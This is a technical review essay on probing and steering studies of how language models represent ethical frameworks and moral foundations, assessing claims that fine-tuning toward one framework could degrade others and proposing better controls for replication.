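# Shared moral representations in language models and the side effects of fine-tuning toward one ethical framework

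## What is claimed, and the terms needed to follow it

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which piece of text is likely to come next, and it writes one piece at a time. Developers then adjust its behaviour through further training, called fine-tuning, some of which concerns morality. Sometimes they want the model to use one ethical framework, a general theory of what makes acts right, more than others. Deontology judges acts by rules and duties, utilitarianism by total welfare, and virtue ethics by character.

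In *Probing ethical framework representations in large language models* (March 2026), Weilun Xu, Alexander Rusnak and Frédéric Kaplan argued that models encode ethical frameworks with partly shared internal features, so a method that changes a model's late layers to improve one framework may distort others. They named three commonly used methods: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). For example, strengthening justice might weaken features that deontology requires. They inferred this risk from probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal states, after finding that a probe for one framework sometimes partly worked on another. They did not train a model to test whether the distortion occurs.

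The inference holds only if three things are true:

1. The frameworks share features inside the model.
2. The model's moral judgments depend on those features.
3. Training on one framework changes the features in a way that harms another.

Any of these can fail on its own. A probe may detect a shared feature that doesn't affect the model's answers. Or the answers may depend on the feature, but training may leave it unchanged or even sharpen it, and sharpening it improves the other framework. The target framework is the one the developer means to strengthen. Spillover is any change, good or bad, that this training causes in a non-target framework, and degradation is negative spillover. Two frameworks are entangled when the model encodes them with partly shared features, so that changing one can change the other.

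The training could still do harm even if one of the three statements is false. If a developer fine-tunes a model on thousands of answers that dismiss Kantian objections, the model may well get worse at Kantian reasoning just from learning those answers, even if no shared feature is involved. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan describe one way the damage could happen, but anyone who has to decide whether to release the model will care about damage from any cause.

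### The five frameworks

Their study covered deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, justice and commonsense morality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), the most familiar forms of deontology hold that some choices are wrong however good their effects. Research on language models often uses Kant's version, which *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) reduces to the demands that people act only on principles they could consistently will as universal laws, and that they always treat others as ends, never merely as means. The same paper uses Jeremy Bentham's form of utilitarianism, in which the right act produces the greatest net balance of good over bad for everyone affected, with each person's welfare counting equally. Virtue ethics starts from the character of the person who acts. Virtue ethicists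 treat the virtues as foundational, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) explains, whereas other theories define them through something else, such as good results or the reliable performance of duty.

Justice and commonsense morality are less obviously rivals to these theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* takes its core definition from Roman law, the will "to render to each his due", and derives from it the requirement to treat relevantly similar cases alike. Utilitarians and deontologists can both try to accommodate that requirement. Commonsense morality is the standards that most people accept intuitively.

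On many questions, all five frameworks reach the same verdict for different reasons. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) gives the example of deceiving a friend. A Kantian refuses because deception treats the friend merely as a means. A utilitarian may refuse because the lie would reduce overall welfare. A virtue ethicist can say that the lie would be dishonest, and someone arguing from justice can say that the friend is owed the truth. Most people would simply call the lie wrong.

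Xu and Sun add that Kantians and utilitarians disagree when a lie would save a life. The utilitarian tells the lie and a strict Kantian does not. According to *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), a virtue ethicist may weigh truthfulness against the virtue of preventing harm. An argument from justice would depend on whether the person deceived had any claim to the truth, and common sense presumably favours the lie. Deontologists disagree with one another about such cases, since some follow W. D. Ross in holding that a duty can give way to a weightier one. The case philosophers call Transplant separates utilitarians from deontologists more clearly. A surgeon could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five, which a simple utilitarian calculation requires and deontologists standardly forbid.

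We should therefore expect some overlap between the frameworks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that any plausible moral theory will address rules, consequences and virtues. A model that encoded deontology and utilitarianism with nothing in common would miss much of moral philosophy.

The words also have a narrower meaning in the experiments. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan trained their probes on ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 short examples that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues collected from English speakers for *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). ETHICS has a different kind of question for each framework.

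| Framework | What an ETHICS item asks |
|---|---|
| Deontology | Is this a reasonable excuse for not doing what someone asked? Does this duty really come with this role? |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two events is more pleasant for the person living through it? |
| Virtue ethics | Does this character trait fit what the person did? |
| Justice | Is this a reasonable ground for treating someone differently, or for saying that someone deserves something? |
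| Commonsense morality | Did the narrator do something clearly wrong? |

The utilitarian items do not involve trading one person's welfare against another's, the part of utilitarianism that people argue about. Hendrycks and colleagues also deliberately left out ambiguous dilemmas and discarded scenarios their annotators disagreed on. ETHICS can show whether a model recognises the considerations each framework emphasises, but it was not meant to test what the model does when the frameworks conflict, as they do over the life-saving lie.

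### Inside the model

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. The vector at a given token after a given layer is a hidden state. Models differ in their number of layers, so layers are easier to compare by depth, which is a layer's position as a percentage of the stack. Xu and Sun took their main readings at layer 20 of 32, a depth of about 63%. "Late" layers are roughly the last third.

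A hidden state can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction is a line in that space along which one concept varies. To find a direction for Kantian ethics, a researcher might record hidden states for the same situations with and without an instruction to reason as a Kantian, subtract one set from the other, and average the differences. Doing the same for utilitarianism gives a second direction. Cosine similarity measures the angle between the two, regardless of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite ways. The part they have in common is their shared component, and it is not always obvious what this represents. Xu and Sun point out that an instruction to reason as a Kantian, unlike a neutral instruction, both tells the model to use a framework and specifies which one, so two such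 directions may be close merely because both instructions tell the model to use a framework.

A probe finds a direction from labelled examples. The researcher labels a set of texts, for instance as reasonable or unreasonable excuses, records the model's hidden states for them, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from those states, without changing the model. If the classifier does well on new texts, this shows only that the hidden states carry information about the label. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) stress in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes detect correlations, and that a successful probe does not show that the network uses the concept. They would use probing only to generate hypotheses for other methods to confirm. Probes can support the claim that frameworks share features, but they do not show whether the model's judgments depend on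 those features.

To learn whether a model's answers depend on a representation, a researcher has to intervene in the model's computation. In steering, the researcher adds a vector to the hidden states while the model is writing, usually at a chosen layer and strength, and looks at how the answer changes. A change shows that the vector has an effect, but that effect may come through the component the frameworks share. Xu and Sun therefore compare each framework's vector with one built in the same way for its competitor.

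### Three ways to train

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers token by token. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as the stage that first teaches a model to respond in a question-and-answer format. A developer who wanted a utilitarian model would write or generate many answers that base their moral reasoning on welfare.

RLHF works on whole answers. People compare answers to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns from their choices to score any answer. The language model then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Lambert notes that this also teaches the model which answers to avoid, but that the reward is at best a stand-in for what people want and a model can over-optimise it.

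DPO uses the same sort of comparisons, but it trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model. In a utilitarian training set, the developer could choose a Kantian answer as the rejected one, or just a badly argued answer. This choice seems likely to matter a great deal for how training affects the model's deontological reasoning.

There is some reason to separate the three methods, which Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan mention together. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* examined 13 open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download, and found a shared set of moral directions that SFT reshaped but later preference learning did not. This finding concerns the models' general training, so a DPO run aimed at one framework might behave differently.

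### What would count as degradation

Suppose a developer has trained a model toward utilitarianism, and a colleague reports that its deontology has got worse. The colleague could mean that the model now chooses the deontological verdict less often by default, when nobody has mentioned a framework. For example, it recommends lying when asked about the life-saving lie. The developer may have wanted this change, at least up to a point, but might not want the model to endorse Transplant as well.

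*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) measures something close to this default. It reports how often models agree with statements typical of each framework after fine-tuning on different ethical constitutions, which are written sets of principles. Agreement with the deontological statements ranged from 13% to 96%. One model agreed with 30% of them and explicitly disagreed with none, so low agreement can reflect not taking a position as well as a change of view.

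Or the colleague could mean that the model applies deontology less well when a user asks for it. For example, a student might request a Kantian analysis of the lie and be told that Kant would allow it because it saves a life. Training toward utilitarianism does not require this, just as a utilitarian philosopher does not have to misreport Kant. Xu and Sun's design separates how well the model applies a framework from which framework it uses by default. They give the model each situation twice, once with a neutral instruction that asks only for a decision and its reasons, and once with an instruction that names a framework. An evaluator, also a language model, then scores the standard the answer uses, how it applies that standard to the situation, and how well the standard supports the conclusion. An answer gets no credit for mentioning Kant or for reaching the Kantian verdict. Scoring reasons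 also works on cases like the deceived friend, where counting verdicts would show no change.

The remaining possibility is that the model no longer distinguishes deontology from the other frameworks. It might give nearly the same mixture of duty and welfare whichever theory the user names, and that mixture could still score fairly well as Kantian reasoning. To detect this, testers have to request each of the two frameworks on the same situation and score every answer for both. In the three models that Xu and Sun tested, requesting either framework raised its own score and lowered the other's. If those scores moved together after fine-tuning, the model would have lost a distinction it had before, which developers are unlikely to want.

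To test the claim, researchers first measure how far the frameworks overlap in the model's hidden states before fine-tuning, then intervene on what they share to check that the model's judgments use it. The model must also take the behavioural tests before fine-tuning, with and without a named framework, to provide a baseline for its later answers. The researchers then fine-tune the model toward the target framework and repeat all the tests.

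## Testing whether a probe for one framework works on another

If a model encodes two ethical frameworks with shared features, a probe that has learned to sort items from one should have some success with items from the other. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan tested this in six open-weight models with between 4 and 72 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers in a network. The smallest was Gemma-3-4B. Three had about 7 billion (Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1), and the largest were Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B. None is newer than 2025. The procedure had four steps:

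1. They turned ETHICS items into prompts with two possible answers, (A) and (B). Deontology prompts ask "Should this scenario occur?", commonsense prompts "Is this morally acceptable?", justice prompts "Is this scenario just?", and virtue prompts "Does this behavior reflect this trait?" Utilitarian prompts describe two events and ask which is preferable. No prompt names a framework, because naming one would test how well the model follows an instruction.
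2. They ran each prompt through the model and recorded the hidden state of its last token at every layer. The last token is the only one whose hidden state can draw on the whole prompt.
3. For each framework and layer, they trained a logistic-regression probe, which computes *p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*). Here *h* is the hidden state, *w* is the direction the probe has found, *b* is a constant that sets the threshold, and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The probe answers yes when *p* is above 0.5 (or, for utilitarian items, that event A is the pleasanter one).
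4. They took the five probes from the layer at 65% depth, which is layer 52 of Llama's 80, and ran each on test items from all five frameworks.

The result is a 5 by 5 transfer matrix, with a row for each training framework and a column for each test framework. The five diagonal cells show how well each probe does on its own framework, and the other twenty show how well each does on the frameworks it wasn't trained on.

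### What the matrix contains

In Llama-3.3-70B, probes reached about 95% accuracy within virtue ethics and 84% within utilitarianism, but they transferred much less well to other frameworks. The deontology probe scored 0.67 on virtue items, and the commonsense probe scored 0.51 on justice items, which is about chance. Xu and colleagues concluded that the model's representations of the frameworks are distinct but entangled.

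Probes failed in different places in other models. In both Qwen models, virtue was separate from the other frameworks. In Mistral, the other frameworks' probes did little better than chance on virtue items, while the virtue probe did moderately well on their items. DeepSeek's commonsense probe failed on every other framework. The paper suggests that Chinese ideas of common sense may explain this, but the Qwen models are also Chinese and don't show this pattern.

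The accuracies are hard to compare because always giving the same answer scores differently on each task. Hendrycks and colleagues paired each virtue scenario in ETHICS with one trait that fits and four that don't, so a classifier that always answered no would be right 80% of the time. On the utilitarian items, the more pleasant event is equally likely to be A or B, so always giving the same answer would be right 50% of the time. If Xu and colleagues kept the original mix of virtue items, 95% is only 15 points better than always answering no, and the deontology probe's 67% is worse.

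### Reading a transfer score

When a probe transfers well between two sets of items, the sets share some feature, but that feature need not be moral. *Rift* (2026), a study of deception, trained a probe on lies about one kind of fact and tested it on lies about other kinds. The probe separated lies from truths perfectly, but the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the structure of the prompts, which followed a common template.

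Chance-level accuracy on a second framework is weak evidence that the two frameworks share nothing, because the probe's direction may transfer even when its threshold does not. A commonsense probe might score every just scenario higher than every unjust one but still classify them all as just, with about 50% accuracy, because justice prompts as a group lie further along its direction. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports this problem with probes for harmful requests, whose thresholds did not transfer between datasets. A better measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It doesn't depend on the threshold, and it would be 1 in the justice example.

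A probe can also learn a direction specific to its training set even when a more general one exists. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes for some kinds of lying failed on other kinds, but a probe trained on all of them together did well on each. A follow-up to the 0.51 result could likewise train one probe on both commonsense and justice items. Even if that probe did well on both, it might just be adding together two unrelated directions, one for each dataset. Training on four frameworks and testing on the fifth would be more convincing.

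A probe that scores far below chance is still separating the two classes, but with the labels reversed. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones. In some early layers the AUROC was close to 0, so the probes separated true from false almost perfectly, but in reverse. In a matrix of ethical frameworks, a score like that would be a sign of strong overlap, though the shared feature might be superficial, as negation was here.

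A probe can fail on a new dataset even when the model has the relevant information. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested a probe for correct answers on a second dataset, where its AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.47 depending on the model. A new probe trained on the second dataset reached 0.99, and its direction was almost at right angles to the first probe's. So a poor score on another ethical framework should prompt a researcher to train a new probe on that framework and compare the two probes.

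Asymmetric transfer, as with virtue in Mistral, needs further explanation because the angle between two directions is the same in either order. Each dataset may make a different cue easiest to learn. The virtue probe may have learned a cue that also varies among the other frameworks' items, while their probes learned cues that are missing from virtue items. The asymmetry would then come from the datasets and would show little about how much the frameworks overlap.

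Xu and colleagues argue that the uneven transfer matrix rules out models having only a single good/bad dimension, because transfer would then be uniform. This would follow if all five tasks asked for a judgment of good or bad, but the virtue task asks whether a trait matches someone's behaviour. The correct answer is yes when "stingy" is paired with stingy behaviour, so a yes can go with a vice as easily as with a virtue. A model with one good/bad dimension and a separate ability to match traits to behaviour would also produce an uneven matrix.

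### Confident failures

The probes were often highly confident when they were wrong. Xu and colleagues measured this with expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size. On failed transfers, the error was above 0.4. A probe that was always 93% confident but right only 51% of the time would have an error of 0.42.

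Xu and colleagues take this as further evidence of entanglement. They argue that items from one framework contain features that another framework's probe detects, so the probe gives confident but wrong answers. But a logistic probe becomes more confident as a hidden state gets further from its threshold, and a change of template can move hidden states a long way. Before applying a probe, Xu and colleagues rescaled the hidden states by the mean and spread of the probe's training data. This does not remove any general difference between, say, commonsense prompts and justice prompts, and that difference alone could make a probe give the same confident answer to every justice item. They do acknowledge that the measure describes the probe's uncertainty, not the model's.

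### Late layers share less by this measure

The warning about fine-tuning concerns methods that change a model's late layers, but in all six models transfer was highest at around 65% depth and then fell toward the output. Xu and colleagues chose that depth for the matrix partly for this reason, so the matrix shows transfer near its highest level. They charted transfer at only four depths (1%, 25%, 65% and 94%), so the exact location of the peak is uncertain.

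This result is hard to reconcile with the warning. If damage spreads through shared features, it should spread most easily where the frameworks share most, and by this measure they share less near the output than at 65% depth. Fine-tuning usually changes earlier layers as well, but if the damage spreads there, the late layers are no longer the main concern. Late probes may also transfer badly because they pick up cues specific to their datasets, even though the frameworks still overlap. In that case, transfer is a poor measure of overlap, and the matrix can't support the warning either. Angles between directions offer a separate check on how overlap changes with depth.

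The paper also recommends 60–70% depth as a promising place to intervene, because the frameworks are already distinct there but not yet highly specialised. By the paper's own measure, this is where changing one framework would be most likely to affect the others.

### Conflict between probes

Xu and colleagues then asked whether a model's answers are less consistent when its deontology and utilitarianism probes disagree. For this they used probes at 90% depth and defined a conflict score:

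*C* = |*p*<sub>d</sub> − *p*<sub>u</sub>| × min(*c*<sub>d</sub>, *c*<sub>u</sub>)

The two probabilities come from the deontology and utilitarianism probes. Each confidence *c* is 2|*p* − 0.5|, which is 0 when *p* is 0.5 and 1 when *p* is 0 or 1. For example, if the deontology probe gives 0.95 and the utilitarianism probe gives 0.10, the probabilities differ by 0.85 and the confidences are 0.90 and 0.80, so the conflict score is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. If the utilitarianism probe gave 0.45 instead, the difference would still be 0.50, but that probe's confidence would be only 0.10 and the score would fall to 0.05.

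They picked scenarios from the top and bottom quarters of the scores and had the model answer each one ten times, with a setting that makes its answers more random. They measured inconsistency by entropy, which is 0 if all ten answers agree, about 0.47 if one differs, and 1 if they split evenly. Conflict and entropy were correlated in all three models they report:

| Model | Correlation | Scenarios |
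|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.36 | 62 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.32 | 62 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.29 | 200 |

Correlations of this size account for roughly 8% to 13% of the variation in entropy, and even this may be too high. Leaving out the middle half of the scenarios tends to inflate a correlation. For Mistral and Llama, Xu and colleagues also kept only 62 of the original 200 scenarios because the rest lacked usable answers. They say that fewer than 5% of answers were unusable, which doesn't easily explain so large a loss. The low-conflict group was also unstable in Llama. When they retrained the probes on resampled data, the scores stayed fairly consistent (a correlation of about 0.76), but the sets of scenarios in the bottom quarter overlapped by only 29%.

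The main missing control is for difficulty. A hard or confusingly worded scenario could make the probes disagree and also make the model waver, without either causing the other. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and propose recalculating the correlation after accounting for how low a probability the model assigns to the text and how narrowly it prefers one answer, but they have not done this.

I would add a problem with what the score means.

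The utilitarianism probe learned to predict whether the event in position A is the more pleasant of two. A deontology prompt contains no pair of events, so the probe's output there is not a utilitarian judgment of the excuse. The two probes learned to predict different things, so opposite outputs need not reflect any tension between duty and welfare.

### The later checks

After submitting the paper, Xu and colleagues ran two further tests of the probes, which did poorly on both. In one, they reworded the test scenarios without changing their meaning. A probe that detects an ethical feature should give nearly the same predictions for both versions, but the correlation between the two sets of predictions was low. They conclude that the probes rely partly on the wording of ETHICS.

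Then they steered the models along the probes' directions. This changed how often a model chose A over B but did not make its ethical judgments more accurate, which suggests that the probes were partly detecting the answer's letter. A model predicts the next token from the hidden state of the last token, and here the next token is likely to be A or B. A model that usually answers these questions correctly will favor the correct letter, so a probe could do well by detecting which letter the model favors. The probes must also have detected something else, since a probe that detected only the letter should transfer well wherever the letters have the same meaning.

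Xu and colleagues maintain that the asymmetric transfer and the changes with depth remain sound as descriptions. These findings do describe how the probes behave on these five sets of prompts, but they are facts about ethical frameworks only if the probes detect something ethical, which the paraphrase test put in doubt. Xu and colleagues also argue that surface cues would have produced uniform transfer. That is true of cues common to all five datasets, but cues specific to one dataset would produce the uneven transfer they found.

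The design makes such problems likely because each framework has its own items, template and question, so comparing two frameworks also means comparing two tasks. The template can't explain a probe's success within a framework, because yes and no items share it, but it can affect transfer. Poulis and colleagues presented the same factual statements with and without a request to judge whether they were correct. For simple facts, the two resulting truth directions were almost at right angles in some layers. In the ethics experiment, the question changes whenever the framework does, so the matrix can't separate the effect of the question from the effect of the framework.

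Even the score of 0.67 for transfer from deontology to virtue may have little to do with ethics. Many deontology items depend on whether an excuse suits a request or a duty suits a role, and virtue items depend on whether a trait suits a behaviour. A feature for whether two pieces of text fit together would help a probe classify both.

### What a repeat should control for

A replication should test every probe on paraphrases, preferably written by people who haven't seen the original templates, because a high score on those templates may not carry over to new wording. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) trained a probe to tell whether a moral question appeals to a rule or to consequences. The probe scored 1.000 on test questions built from the same templates as the training set, but so did a classifier that only counted words. On 32 newly written questions, the probe fell to 0.594 (19 correct)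 and the word-counting classifiers to 0.500 or below. Guessing would do at least as well as the probe about one time in five. A hand-made list of keywords scored 0.750 on the same questions. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) describes probes for truth as similarly sensitive to paraphrases and even typos.

The datasets for each framework should also use the same situations and templates. Shi's design partly does this by posing a rule-based and a consequence-based question about each scenario and asking in both cases whether the action is acceptable. To compare frameworks, researchers could show the model one set of situations with one neutral question, and have philosophers label what each theory would permit. A deontology probe and a utilitarianism probe would then differ only in the labels used to train them. Because the theories agree about most everyday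 cases, their labels would mostly match, and transfer would be high for that reason alone. Researchers should therefore separately report transfer on the more informative cases where the theories disagree, such as Transplant or the life-saving lie. They should also present every item twice with the meanings of A and B swapped, so that a probe can't succeed just by detecting the answer letter.

Control labels test how much of a probe's score comes from its capacity to learn. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) trains probes on arbitrary labels as well as real ones, and defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the arbitrary one. The arbitrary labels must depend on a feature that recurs across items, or no probe could predict them on new ones. In ETHICS, every virtue item with the same trait word could get the same random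 label. If a probe did nearly as well on those labels as on the real ones, it might be memorising which traits usually go with a yes.

Xu and colleagues chose not to use control labels and argue that their later checks are more informative. Those checks probably are more informative for detecting reliance on wording, but shuffled labels would also help interpret the transfer matrix. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles the real labels among hidden states from the same position in a text, so that a probe can't gain from position alone. A repeat of the ethics experiment could shuffle labels within each framework, retrain the probes and recompute all twenty transfer scores many times. Those scores would show how often a probe reaches 0.67 when it has learned nothing about the framework.

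## Measuring the angles between moral directions, layer by layer

Comparing the directions themselves, instead of testing one framework's probe on another's items, avoids the problem of thresholds that don't transfer. The researcher takes one direction per concept at a given layer, from a probe's weights or from a difference of averages, and computes the cosine similarity of each pair. For two directions *u* and *v*, it is

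cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u*·*v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

where *u*·*v* multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results, and |*u*| is the length of *u*. In a space with 2,048 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine within 0.05 of zero. A cosine of 0.2 therefore can't easily be put down to chance, although it means an angle of about 78 degrees.

### Shared and specific parts

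Suppose hidden states had only three dimensions, for moral seriousness, duty and welfare. Let the deontology direction be *d* = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the utilitarianism direction be *u* = (0.6, 0, 0.8). Both have length 1, so their cosine is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. They share the part (0.6, 0, 0), while (0, 0.8, 0) is specific to deontology and (0, 0, 0.8) to utilitarianism. If training moved a hidden state one unit along *d*, its projection onto *u* would rise by 0.36, entirely because of the shared part.

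The dimensions in a real model aren't labeled, so researchers have to estimate the shared part. With two directions of equal length, they can use the average, here (0.6, 0.4, 0.4), and treat half the difference, (0, 0.4, −0.4), as what separates the two. Adding half the difference to the average gives *d*, and subtracting it gives *u*. But the average still contains half of the part specific to each direction. With six directions, it would contain only a sixth of each specific part.

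The cosine also depends on which baseline is subtracted from the text about each framework. If a researcher subtracts neutral text, anything that moral texts have in common counts as shared. Subtracting the average of the other frameworks removes that common part. For example, if six directions of equal length all have a cosine of 0.26 with one another under the neutral baseline, switching to the second baseline changes every cosine to −0.2. The result would be the same if they had started at 0.9. With only two frameworks, the second baseline always gives −1.

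### Six moral foundations against neutral text

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured these angles for the six categories of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory of what people care about morally: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The paper also calls these categories "frameworks", but they are kinds of moral concern rather than theories of right action.

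Reblitz-Richardson tested three small models from the research institute Ai2: the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, and OLMoE, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. None had gone through instruction training. For each foundation, Reblitz-Richardson had another language model write 40 moral sentences, each paired with a neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic. The researcher then trained a probe at each layer to tell 32 of the moral sentences from their neutral partners, and used the probe's weights as the foundation's direction.

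At layer 7 of the smaller OLMo-2, the cosines between the directions for the fifteen pairs of foundations ranged from 0.19 (care and authority) to 0.33 (loyalty and authority), with a mean of 0.26. Reblitz-Richardson built directions in the same way for six non-moral concepts, such as tense, sentiment and grammaticality, and their mean cosine was only 0.013. The moral directions therefore share something that this kind of probe doesn't produce automatically.

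What the six probes share may be little more than moral content. Each probe separates moral sentences from neutral ones, so each can learn whatever marks a sentence as moral. The non-moral concepts, such as tense and sentiment, have no common subject. Six sports or six emotions would make a fairer comparison. Reblitz-Richardson also acknowledges that the shared part could be emotional charge, but didn't run the control that would test this.

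The cosine also depends on the method. At the first layer, subtracting averages gave 0.41, while using probe weights gave 0.22. Comparing the non-moral concepts with a single pool of neutral sentences, instead of a matched partner for each, raised their mean cosine from 0.013 to 0.53, twice the moral figure. To interpret a reported cosine of 0.5 between two ethical frameworks, a developer needs to know whether both were compared with the same neutral texts.

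With 32 pairs per foundation, each probe fit 2,049 parameters to 64 examples. When Reblitz-Richardson resampled the pairs and retrained the probes, the new directions had a mean cosine of about 0.8 with the originals from layer 6 onward, and somewhat less in earlier layers. Such sampling noise generally pulls the cosine between two separately estimated directions toward zero, so the true cosine between foundations may be higher than the measured 0.26.

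A second dataset gives more reason for caution. Reblitz-Richardson also estimated directions in the 7-billion-parameter model from 30 published vignettes, five per foundation. Directions for the same foundation were less similar across the two datasets (cosines of 0.07 to 0.21) than directions for different foundations were within the original dataset (mean cosine of 0.41 by the same method). Estimates from five vignettes are noisy, but much of what these directions capture may still be specific to the dataset.

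### What effective dimension adds

A set of directions can also be summarised by its effective dimension, the number of independent axes needed to describe most of the variation among them. Reblitz-Richardson subtracted the mean of the six directions and counted the principal components (the axes of greatest remaining variation) needed to explain 90% of the variance. The count was five at every layer of every model.

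Five is the maximum score, because subtracting the mean of six vectors leaves at most five independent ones. Six random directions also score five, as Reblitz-Richardson notes, so the score isn't evidence that the foundations are related. The evidence against a collapse into one general moral direction is the low cosine. The paper takes the score to rule out collapse too, but it doesn't, because subtracting the mean removes most of what the directions share before the count. Six directions with cosines of 0.99 would still score five if their small remaining differences were about equal.

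In the same paper, Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas that set two foundations against each other, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. The plane through the two relevant foundation directions accounted for about 9% of a dilemma direction's squared length, compared with 4% for planes through unrelated foundations. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the remaining 90% or so encodes the conflict itself. It may also reflect style, since the dilemmas were short narratives and the other sentences were plain statements. Either way, the overlap between two foundation directions is weak evidence of how a model represents a conflict between them.

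### Foundations against social conventions

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared moral scenarios with breaches of social convention, which are odd or impolite but not immoral. They wrote roughly 200 scenarios for each of five foundations (leaving out liberty) and for convention, then subtracted the convention average from each foundation's average to get a direction for that foundation. This is a harder comparison than neutral text because it removes much of what reports of misbehaviour have in common. They tested 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters: seven base models and the instruction-tuned version of each.

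Yu and colleagues tested the directions on ordinary writing by projecting Reddit posts, which people had labelled by moral foundation, onto them. In all seven base models, posts about each foundation scored higher on that foundation's direction than the comparison posts did, at least at the best layer. The researchers conclude that next-word prediction alone is enough to form separate directions for the foundations.

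The differences on Reddit posts were modest, though the paper calls the directions highly separable. The median AUROC across the base models was 0.61 for authority, the foundation that stood out most, and 0.56 for loyalty. Guessing would give 0.5. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the layer that separated the posts best.

The foundations can each be separable from convention and still overlap with one another. When Yu and colleagues compared them in pairs, loyalty and authority almost coincided in all 14 models. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, and sanctity was distinct from the others in 12. Moral Foundations Theory groups care with fairness, and loyalty with authority and sanctity, so the models only partly matched the theory.

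Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *The Straight and Narrow*, using a third baseline. They gave Llama-3.1 pairs of sentences with the same opening, one with a virtuous ending and one with a vicious ending. They then subtracted the vicious average from the virtuous one, which cancels the topic and keeps the difference between good and bad. Adding the fairness or loyalty vector to the model's hidden states also raised a probe's reading for respect for authority, while the sanctity vector mostly affected sanctity. Reblitz-Richardson's highest cosine at layer 7 was also between loyalty and authority. Three different baselines link these foundations, so the link is less likely to be an artefact of one method.

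### What post-training changed

Yu and colleagues found that the effect of post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant, on the foundations depended on the model family. They measured how far apart the two groups of posts lay on a direction, in units of the spread within each group. In base models, this separation ranged from 0.16 to 0.71. Post-training raised the separation for care by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B and for sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral-7B. It lowered the separation for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B, by between 0.09 and 0.34, and changed none by more than 0.14 in Llama-3.1-70B.

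Some of the declines may come from how they chose the layer. They compared each pair of models at the layer where the base model separated the posts best, and a score selected for being high tends to be lower on a second measurement. This selection effect can't explain the increases. Another change favours post-training. In a third of the layers of the base Llama-3.1-8B, on average, posts about a foundation scored lower on its direction than the comparison posts. After post-training, this happened in only 4% of layers.

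So fine-tuning can sharpen moral distinctions as well as blur them. But the companies trained these models as general assistants without targeting one moral foundation, so the comparison can't show how training toward one foundation would affect the others.

Yu and colleagues also looked for smaller components inside the foundation directions. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. In two of the models, the dictionary had about 131,000 features, of which 64 were active for any one token. For each foundation, they took the ten features closest to its direction and had a language model describe the texts that activated them most.

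In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, care split into features for physical suffering and emotional distress, and authority into features for government regulation and hierarchical roles. Changing one of these features might affect others less than changing a whole foundation would. But many of the features seem to represent topics rather than moral standards. One "care" feature in the base model responded to early childhood development, and an "authority" feature in a Qwen model responded to the founding of institutions. A model could represent these topics separately without separately representing the reasons an act is wrong.

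### Rule or consequence, permitted or forbidden

The strongest evidence for separation comes from Shi, who varied each question's framing independently of its correct verdict. The question appealed either to a rule or to consequences, and the correct verdict was either "acceptable" or "unacceptable". Because all four combinations were equally common, a probe for the framing couldn't succeed by detecting the verdict, or vice versa.

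Shi trained one probe for framing and one for verdict in each of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, then projected the examples onto the two probe directions. Positions on the framing direction had a correlation of at least 0.87 with the framing, and positions on the verdict direction had a correlation of at least 0.85 with the verdict. The correlation between the two sets of positions was below 0.04 in absolute value. The probes could not both have done so well if the models had placed everything on a single scale from lenient to strict.

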